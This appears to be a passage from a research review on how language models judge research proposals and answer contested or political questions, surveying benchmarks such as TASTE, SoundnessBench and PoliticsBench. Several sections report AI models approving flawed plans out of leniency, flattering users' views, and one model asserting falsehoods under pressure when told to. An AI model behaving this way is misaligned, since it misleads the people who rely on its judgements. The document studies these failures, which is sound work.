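Discussion raised agreement only among the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, not overall. Talking may have helped them recognise which of their opinions were well founded. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than pool opinions. But the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons and the 59% from 70, so chance could easily produce a nine-point gap.

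Excluding close calls also raised agreement. For confident preferences between proposals that answered different questions, it went from 64% to 79% when counting only pairs whose two scores from the researcher differed by at least two points.

A model sorted 129 disagreements from the discussion transcripts by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More time would probably resolve most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The disagreements in this last group are close to those over contested questions, even though everyone involved was an expert.

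### How the models did

The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the confident researcher's preference on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on 41%.

Each model's score has a margin of about plus or minus ten points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best score would have had a roughly even chance of reaching 60%. Two other results suggest that Fable was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and when it could read the questions that the proposals answered, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs where those questions differed.

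The human figure is uncertain as well. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs that include none of those four, human agreement falls to 70%, while Fable scores 62%. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas the models had no such discussion. The models were probably behind, but the test is too small to show by how much.

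The models' errors followed a pattern. Everyone was instructed to judge the proposals on their merits, not on how well they answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well they answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, though the test covered only 18 pairs.

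Baig and colleagues also asked those five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but these ratings barely predicted the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51), so the models could detect something that mattered to the researchers, but these ratings had little connection with the models' own preferences.

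### Learning taste from journals

If models lack only the experts' weighting, they might learn it from examples of past decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, took their examples from academic journals. They reduced each article to a short pitch of its research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, names and journal. The task was to place each pitch in one of four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", which were based on the standing of the journal that had published the article.

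A study trained models on 4,479 management research pitches labelled by tier, then tested them on 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025. It gave the same task to 11 leading models from early 2026, 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers.

| | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
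| Best leading model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on journal tiers | 59.2% |

Qwen3-4B is a small transformer with about four billion parameters. It gives its verdict as a single token without writing out any reasoning first, so one forward pass was enough to beat every other entry. Before the training, it scored close to chance. This is strong evidence that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent a model from learning this kind of judgement.

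Writing out reasons did not help. Reinforcement learning with a chain of thought reached only 40.3%, and across eight social sciences GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%). Recognising a promising pitch apparently doesn't require the many dependent steps that a chain of thought helps with.

The comparison with the experts is less even than it looks in the table. The experts' majority vote excludes 31 tied pitches, and each pitch had only about three expert ratings on average. The experts also hadn't studied thousands of labelled pitches for this task, and might have done better after similar practice.

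A larger problem is that the test scores the model on predicting the journal's tier, which Gong and colleagues call a proxy, rather than on judging the quality of the idea. An article's data and methods also affect where it is published, but the pitch leaves both out. Journals may also favour fashionable topics or a particular framing, in which case a model could score well by recognising those. Every pitch came from a published article, so the test doesn't show whether the model would reject an idea that no journal would publish.

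Two further experiments are relevant to this worry but don't resolve it. In one, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. It also put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards, but changing fashions would also make old examples less useful, and the older set was smaller. In the other experiment, Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea. GPT-4.1, trained on the same journal tiers, fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, apparently because it had depended on details of the longer text.

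Training worked in all eight fields, and the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. On the tenth of pitches where the trained models were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average, so an editor could use them to sort the clearest cases and leave the rest to people.

### Ranking well and grading badly

How well models appear to judge research ideas depends on the format of the test. The leading models' 31.1% suggests almost no ability. But when Gong and colleagues asked which of two management pitches was better, a test where guessing would give 50%, three leading models were right 74% to 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached 76.0% without special training and 84.3% with it.

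The models often identified the better pitch but were poor at sorting pitches into tiers. Six of the 11 leading models put no pitches in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier.

The human experts had some of this difficulty too. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.047 when only choosing the same tier counted as agreement, and 0.307 when near misses also received credit. They roughly agreed on which ideas were better but set the boundaries between tiers differently.

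### Approving flawed experiments

Excessive leniency matters most when a model has to reject something. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot research plans whose experiments could not properly test their hypotheses. The researchers extracted 1,099 plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They classed each plan as sound or unsound using the conference reviewers' soundness scores, and dropped papers with middling scores or much disagreement between reviewers.

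With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound plans and 91.8% of the sound ones. GPT-4o approved 94.5% of the unsound plans. GPT-5.4 distinguished best between the two, rejecting 64.6% of the unsound plans and approving 74.6% of the sound ones.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. Approval of unsound plans fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones fell to 36.2%. Averaging the share of unsound plans rejected and the share of sound plans approved separates discernment from strictness, because a model that guesses scores 50% however strict it is. The average score was 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, so the new instruction made the models stricter but no better at telling good plans from bad. Individual models varied. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 rejected every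 plan and fell from 70% to 50%.

The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so their scores might reflect flaws that nobody could find in the plan alone. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the plans from the same text that the models received. The models approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved when the reviewers' scores determined which of the 327 were unsound.

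The published rates can also be used to compare the two groups of people. They agreed on about 260 of the 327 plans, or 80%. The researchers who saw only the plans rejected about 92% of those the reviewers had scored as unsound, but approved only about 58% of those scored as sound. With the same information, these researchers therefore erred towards rejection, while the models erred towards approval. The researchers averaged 75% on the measure above, compared with 59% for the models on the same plans.

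### Where people agree

If models pick up some of the standard that people share, they should do best on cases where people agree. SoundnessBench can be used to test this because two groups of people judged the same 327 plans. The table shows how often the models approved each kind of plan under the ordinary prompt. The middle two rows are estimates derived from the published rates.

| Who considered the plan sound | Number of plans | Approved by the models |
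|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and researchers | 69 | 92% |
| Researchers only | 17 | about 88% |
| Reviewers only | 50 | about 71% |
| Neither | 191 | 63% |

The models approved a plan more often when more of the people approved it, so their verdicts partly track the people's. But the models' threshold for approval is so low that they still approved most of the plans that both groups had rejected.

TASTE gives weaker support. Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with the label, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where most disagreed. With only 16 pairs in the second group, that difference means little, and another model, Kimi K3, showed almost no difference (57% and 56%).

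How often a model agrees with people therefore depends partly on which cases are tested. A tester who keeps only clear-cut cases will report a higher figure than one who keeps the close calls. Results on the close calls are important for anyone who wants to use a model as a judge, because a second opinion would be most useful there.

### Competing explanations for the poor scores

Of the proposed explanations, a lack of suitable examples has the best experimental support. In Gong and colleagues' study, training on past decisions improved results in all 24 combinations of model and field, by 35 points on average, without changing the architecture. Putting a few examples in the prompt is much less reliable. When Baig and colleagues added the researchers' past scores and comments to the instructions, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations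 often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

In Lin and colleagues' study, fine-tuning captured some experts' taste much better than others'. Journal tiers may be easier to learn than one person's taste because each publication decision combines the views of several reviewers and editors, and the training set contained thousands of these decisions.

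Gong and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models too lenient because people tend to reward encouraging replies. This would fit the empty bottom tier. But Ho and colleagues found that the base and post-trained versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model were similarly inclined to approve plans. That counts against post-training as the sole cause, although it is only one model family. The source text might also contribute, because the plans keep nearly the original wording of papers written to persuade reviewers. Removing the leniency would not be enough, since the stricter prompt did not make the models more discerning.

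Some models may lack information about the subject or about what the judges want. Ho and colleagues tried a system that searches the scientific literature before it scores a plan. Even at a demanding threshold, it approved 65.7% of the unsound plans in the part of the test that allowed a fair comparison. Giving models the judges' standard worked better. In TASTE, giving five leading models the researchers' scoring instructions raised their average accuracy from 47% to 55%, and Fable's from 46% to 60%.

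GPT-5.4 could also detect serious flaws when they were obvious. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound plans and replaced their experiments with ones that badly mismatched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It did worse on subtler weaknesses, such as an unfair comparison in an otherwise sensible plan.

Noise in the human labels lowers scores on TASTE, because even a perfect judge would disagree with some of them. It explains the SoundnessBench results less well. Random labelling mistakes would make a model appear wrong about both sound and unsound plans, but these models' errors were mostly approvals of unsound plans. Replacing the reviewers' labels with those of a second group also hardly changed the result.

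Noise does less harm in training data than in a test. If each past decision is a little unreliable but the mistakes are independent, a model trained on thousands of decisions can learn the common pattern without learning the mistakes. This may be why Qwen3-4B predicted journal tiers better than a panel of editors who could barely agree on them. A bias shared by all the decisions would not average out.

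## How models answer questions on which people differ

Reviewers who score research plans partly share a standard, even if they apply it unevenly. Contested questions, such as whether to restrict gun ownership, have no shared standard for an answer key. Researchers can still test whether a model recognises that a question is contested, which people give answers like its own, and whether its answers stay the same when the question is reworded.

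### Telling a fact from an opinion

CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software, includes a task in which programs label sentences from news articles as objective or subjective. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, tried several prompts on English sentences, about a quarter of which were subjective. For each of the two labels they calculated

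F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision, the share of sentences given the label that deserved it, and R is recall, the share of sentences deserving the label that got it. Averaging the two F1 scores gives macro F1. A program that called every sentence objective would be right 75% of the time but would score only 0.43.

| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | Precision on "subjective" | Recall on "subjective" | Macro F1 |
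|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Request based on the labellers' guidelines | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Guidelines and six labelled examples | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

With the short request, the model must have labelled about half the sentences subjective. The guidelines and examples more than doubled its precision without changing its weights, so its first score was low mostly because it drew the boundary between subjective and objective in a different place. RoBERTa, a smaller transformer fine-tuned on labelled English sentences, scored 0.70. Having one model argue for each label and a third decide raised the best score only to 0.77.

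Recognising a factual claim is easier than judging whether it is true. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, a 2025 comparison of models as fact-checkers in several languages, found that the models made more errors on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions.

### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

An adviser also has to keep track of what the other person believes, true or not. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced KaBLE, a 13,000-question test of this, in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and published results for 24 models in 2025. According to Nature Asia's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards correctly judged about 91% of both true and false statements. However, when a user wrote "I believe that…", these models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. The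 reduction was only 1.6% when the belief was someone else's, such as Mary's. For older models, the two figures were 38.6% and 15.5%.

James Zou, who led the work with Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes people use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering the question.

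A model that could not represent false beliefs should fail with Mary too. The newer models rarely did, which suggests that they can report a false belief but tend to correct the user instead. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten open models, using 1,000 statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models acknowledged true beliefs more often than false ones, by 28 percentage points after "I believe" and by 50 after "I vaguely remember". After "I seriously doubt", they acknowledged false beliefs more often, by 14 points.

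When the models checked the facts in their chains of thought, they answered correctly on only 25% of false beliefs, compared with 76% when they didn't. Nguyen and Salim then tried prompts that required or forbade fact-checking. Of the false beliefs introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", the models acknowledged 48% with no instruction, 37% when the prompt required fact-checking, and 81% when it forbade it.

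So most of the failure comes from a default that a one-sentence instruction can change. The size of the gain is less certain, because the correct answer to every question was "Yes", and an instruction that only made the models more agreeable would also have raised their scores.

A further experiment by Nguyen and Salim did control for agreeableness. They weakened the attention from the answer to the disputed claim. Llama 3.1 8B then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%, while its accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects. Attention to the claim therefore contributes to the error in at least one model, but the written instruction helped far more without any change to the mechanism.

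### Measuring whose views a model's answers resemble

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls to nine models. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. When the K possible answers have a natural order, a suitable measure for one question is

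similarity = 1 − Σₖ |Fₘ(k) − Fₚ(k)| / (K − 1)

Here Fₘ(k) is the share of the model's probability on the first k answers, Fₚ(k) is the share of people who chose one of those answers, and k runs from 1 to K − 1. The sum is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose 20% of people think their country spends too much on defence, 30% think it spends about the right amount, and 50% think it spends too little. The table compares this measure with total variation distance, which ignores the order of the answers.

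| The model always answers | Similarity | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Too much" | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| "About right" | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| "Too little" | 0.65 | 0.5 |

A similarity of 0.65 could therefore come from a model that always takes the middle position or from one that always sides with the largest group.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people than base models did. The same year, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, used Jensen–Shannon distance to compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries. The Anthropic model's answers were closest to those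 of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as somebody from another country moved its answers towards that country's, but they sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the question into that country's language did not reliably move the answers closer.

### Political slant in newer models

Recent tests still mostly find that models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through 20 role-played scenarios in four stages and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is not clearly different from zero. No model's average moved by more than 8.5 points from the first stage to the last.

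*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic axis and a social one, and averaged each model's answers over 300 configurations of the test. Larger models mostly fell in the left-wing, libertarian quarter. Because the order of the options varied, a model that always picked option A would end up in the centre. A central position can therefore mean that a model gave moderate answers or that its answers had nothing to do with the statements. The paper warns against treating every result as evidence of a stable ideology.

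The lean may begin before post-training. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted texts by political parties in 37 languages, using perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Texts from far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts from social-democratic parties. Lerner and Yvon attribute this pattern to pretraining because it was much the same in base models and their post-trained versions.

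A model can predict a party's language well without expressing the party's opinions. A party's texts may also be hard to predict because they are rare in the training data or use unusual vocabulary. Post-training could therefore leave perplexity almost unchanged and still alter which opinions a model expresses, as the results of Santurkar and colleagues suggest it did.

### The companies' own tests

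AI companies have a political reason to show that their models are neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test of political bias while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". The test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy and one supporting Republican healthcare policy, and checks whether both get equally thorough help. It uses 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics and doesn't compare models with public opinion.

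| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 also graded a sample, and the two models agreed on 92% of it, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

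A model can score high here and still get a left-wing score on PoliticsBench, because it can write equally good essays for both parties yet lean one way when a role-play requires a choice.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five political slants each. A version of GPT-5 gave each answer a bias score from 0 to 1. Answers counted as biased if they dismissed the user's view, amplified it, stated a personal opinion, covered the sides unequally, or refused without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Bias was slight on neutral prompts and moderate on emotionally charged ones.

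OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so this figure is little evidence of how often bias appears in the ones that are. If one response in a thousand dealt with a political subject, bias in nearly 10% of those would still give an overall rate just under 0.01%.

### The same question asked another way

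Most measurements of a model's politics rely on multiple-choice questions, which users seldom ask. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models often did not choose an option unless the prompt forced them to. The answers changed depending on how the prompt forced a choice and after small changes in wording, and they changed again when the models could reply freely. A score from one version of the questionnaire therefore may not predict a model's answers to another version, or what it will write when a user asks for help with an essay on taxation.

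Another check is to negate a statement, since a consistent respondent who agrees with it should reject its negation. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models this way on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). GPT-4o-mini scored +2 on "Climate change is an important problem to address" and −2 on its negation, and all six models reversed their answers on vaccination too. None of the six went from disagreement to agreement when a statement that only believers can be moral was negated, and GPT-4o-mini scored −1 on both versions. The negated sentence, which begins "One cannot only be moral if…", is awkward enough to confuse a person, so some of this inconsistency may come from the wording.

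### Preferences where no answer is right

It is hard to study models' preferences with political questions because companies train models specifically on how to handle them. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which hardly anyone would train a model to be neutral: numbers, first names and names for fictional cities. For each subject, they formed 200 pairs, presented each pair in both orders, and asked for a preference in 50 different wordings, which gave 20,000 comparisons per subject for each model.

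The table shows how often the item with a given feature won. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Name more popular for babies in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name more popular for babies in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
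| Name starts with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Name shown first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |

The models had clear preferences among names, and these were largely the same across models. They favored recent names and names that begin with a vowel. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the preference for recent names, because names that were more common in the whole population had no advantage. The models were also tested for a sound effect based on an experiment in which people match the made-up word "bouba" to a round shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. They chose names with more of the soft "bouba" sounds 53% to 62% of the time, a much weaker preference than the one for an opening vowel.

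The last row shows that an individual choice can depend on the order of the options. If Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first name 82% of the time across both orders, reversing the order must have changed its choice in at least 64% of cases. GPT-5 Mini had almost no overall preference for either position on names, but on cities it favoured whichever came second.

For every feature examined closely, answers also varied across the 50 wordings by more than chance would explain. Some differences were easy to explain. When asked which name it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the one that comes first in the alphabet. Other differences had no obvious cause. "Please identify your preferred option" sometimes gave unusual results, although a person would probably take it to mean the same as "Which do you prefer?"

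Blumer and colleagues mostly used smaller, cheaper models, and larger ones may be more consistent. Parents who ask an assistant to choose between two names can check the answer by asking again with the names reversed.

### Agreeing with the user

A user's own opinion of a poem often changes a model's verdict on its quality, though it should not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that assistants gave more favourable feedback on the same text when the user claimed to like it. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 test found that emotionally charged political prompts made answers less neutral, and that strongly liberal prompts did so more than strongly conservative ones.

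How readily a model gives in to a user seems to depend on its training. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) scored how well models resisted false premises, such as the flat Earth assumed in a request for a flight plan. Among nine large models, scores ranged from 0.25 for Grok 4 to a perfect 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. The ranking deserves little weight, because the study gave all 18 of its models the same 21 prompts to test many traits, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers. The false premises also concerned matters of fact, and a model that rejects a flat Earth may still praise any poem the user admires.

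Newer models do not always resist pressure better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed standing instructions to assert something false when the harm seemed low.

Sycophancy is hard to measure on contested questions because it is sometimes useful for a model to adapt its answer to the user. A user who says she cares most about animal suffering should get different advice about meat from one who cares mainly about cost. The advice is sycophantic if it changes to match the conclusion she hopes to hear while her values and circumstances stay the same. A fair test would therefore vary only the user's stated conclusion.

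### What changing answers imply about opinions

If reversing two options reverses a model's choice, the choice is poor evidence of a preference for either, but the model may still have preferences on other questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's choice of names depended heavily on their order, yet it chose larger numbers 79% of the time, averaged over both orders and all 50 wordings. Each question therefore has to be tested separately for a stable preference.

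An average agreement rate can hide how much a model's answers depend on wording. Suppose two models each agree with a statement in 60% of all trials. One agrees 60% of the time under each of ten wordings, and the other always agrees under six of the wordings and never under the remaining four. The first leans mildly toward agreement however the statement is worded, while the second's answer depends entirely on the wording, so a user who sees only one wording could mistake that answer for a firm opinion. Reporting the spread across wordings, as Blumer and colleagues do, distinguishes the two cases.

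People's survey answers also change with the wording and order of questions, and pollsters don't conclude from this that the public has no opinions. A fair test would give people and models the same reworded questions and compare how much their answers change. Until then, the evidence supports only limited statements, such as that a model tends to give left-leaning answers on a certain kind of test. Calling the model left-wing means assuming that it would show the same tendency in the conversations people have with it.

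### Confidence where people disagree

A model could also represent disagreement by being less certain. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this when detecting sarcasm, detecting offensive language, and classifying sentiment as positive or negative. Three to six people had labelled each text. The models give a label, an explanation that mentions why readers might disagree, and a confidence between 50% and 100%.

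Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates examples, with more weight on the label when people agreed and more on the explanation when they didn't. The second is reinforcement learning, which rewards good explanations and also

1 − |q − h|

where h is the share of people who chose a label and q is the probability that the model's answer implies for it. Suppose three of five people find a comment offensive. A model that answers "offensive" with 95% confidence earns 0.65 for this part, and one that answers with 60% confidence earns the full 1.

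Penalising the absolute gap between the stated probability and the target encourages exaggeration when the target is a single right-or-wrong outcome. Here the target is the observed share, so the best policy is to state that share. However, the reward can favour the minority's answer over an overconfident majority answer. Answering "not offensive" with 55% confidence implies a 45% probability of "offensive" and earns 0.85, more than the majority's answer earns when given with too much confidence, so the rest of the training has to keep the label in line with the majority.

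Lu and colleagues report that their method matched human disagreement better, reduced overconfidence on borderline texts and generalized better to new data, without reducing task performance. So a transformer can learn to express this kind of uncertainty, even though ordinary training on majority labels teaches it to ignore the disagreement.

Five labels give only a rough estimate of what a population thinks. If 70% of all readers would find a comment offensive, the share among five random readers typically differs from that figure by about 20 percentage points. The tasks also don't show how well the method would work on questions of value. Readers often disagree about sarcasm because they can't tell what the writer meant, which the writer could clear up, but nobody can settle a dispute about abortion that way.

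### Where models agree with each other

The shared preference for large numbers and recent names suggests that models from different companies converge. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this on a much larger scale by having 21 models choose the better of two replies in 50,013 pairs, and separately compare the replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and caution. In one pair about home workouts, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which reply was better. Yet all 19 found the same reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found the other more insightful.

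| Who judged | Agreed on the better reply | Agreed on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models, all pairs | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 21 models, pairs with much disagreement | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 7 people, 21 disputed cases | 57.6% | 92.8% |

The low figures in the middle column are expected, because the researchers selected the disputed pairs for disagreement about the winner. The high agreement on attributes is more informative. Models describe the replies similarly but weigh the attributes differently when choosing a winner, as did the small sample of people.

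Cao and colleagues estimated those weights by fitting a formula that predicts each model's choice from its verdicts on the attributes. The weights were stable within a model but differed considerably between models, with an average correlation of 0.61, so convergence has limits. Even two of Google's Gemma models differed. One gave instruction-following more weight than correctness, and the other gave empathy more weight than correctness.

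Changing only these weights to fit a chosen set of reference judgements raised the models' average agreement with that set from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. The models' separate judgements already contained much of the information needed for a different verdict. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini already had much of the information it needed to separate opinions from facts, and a better prompt helped it do so.

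When two models chose different replies as the winner, they agreed on which reply was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for which was more harmful. Factual accuracy was among the attributes with the least agreement, though one might expect it to have the most. Some disputes that look like differences of taste may therefore be disputes about facts.

Similar models are poor sources of second opinions because they may share a bias. If three assistants all recommend the same name for a baby, for example, they may agree because of a shared bias. The seven models with similar scores on PoliticsBench may also share a bias.

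### What developers tell models to do

Developers guide how models answer contested questions rather than relying on pretraining alone. In its 2025 post, Anthropic asks Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to use neutral terms, and to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, in words their supporters would accept. It also asks Claude to present several perspectives where either evidence or moral opinion is divided. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) repeats the aim of giving accurate and balanced answers ahead of the US midterm elections.

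Anthropic pursues these aims partly through standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation on the company's website. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving a personal opinion, although Claude may offer views on other matters. Businesses that build on Claude can set different rules. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document that describes its intended character.

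OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* explains that users can adjust the tone of answers without changing the facts. OpenAI's bias test penalises a model for presenting political opinions as its own and for refusing, without good reason, to discuss a political question. Anthropic's test also records refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Both companies therefore expect a model to discuss abortion at length without saying which side is right.

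These rules make it harder to find out what a model "really thinks". When Claude declines to give an opinion on gun control, it does so because Anthropic trained it to, so the refusal is not evidence that a transformer cannot form a consistent view. An opinion obtained by forcing the model to choose is equally hard to interpret, because the prompt has pushed the model away from its trained behaviour.

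### Whether a model should take a side

The best argument for restraint is scale. A columnist with strong views competes with other columnists, but one assistant may talk to hundreds of millions of people, often in private, and a slight push in one direction could affect many of them at once. Anthropic adds that users should be free to reach their own judgements. Models' answers are also unstable, and an answer that depends on which option came first shouldn't be presented to the user as a considered opinion.

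Critics can reply that neutrality requires taking positions, because somebody has to decide which questions are open, and people disagree about that too. Treating vaccine safety as a debate between two equal sides would mislead users about the evidence. Anthropic's rule avoids this in principle, since it calls for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking. But a test that rewards equal help for both sides can't detect whether one side's essay contains more falsehoods.

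A model that states no opinion can still favour one side through the facts it selects or the order in which it presents them, and readers may find an open opinion easier to discount than a hidden slant. This is a good reason to measure unequal coverage, as OpenAI does, but a weaker reason to have models state opinions, because a stated opinion would not make the rest of the answer more balanced.

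Declining to take a side helps the user least when the decision is personal. Someone who asks "Should I become a vegetarian?" may already know the arguments and want help reaching a conclusion. A model that takes no side can still work out what that person's values imply, and which fact or value would have to be different for the answer to change.
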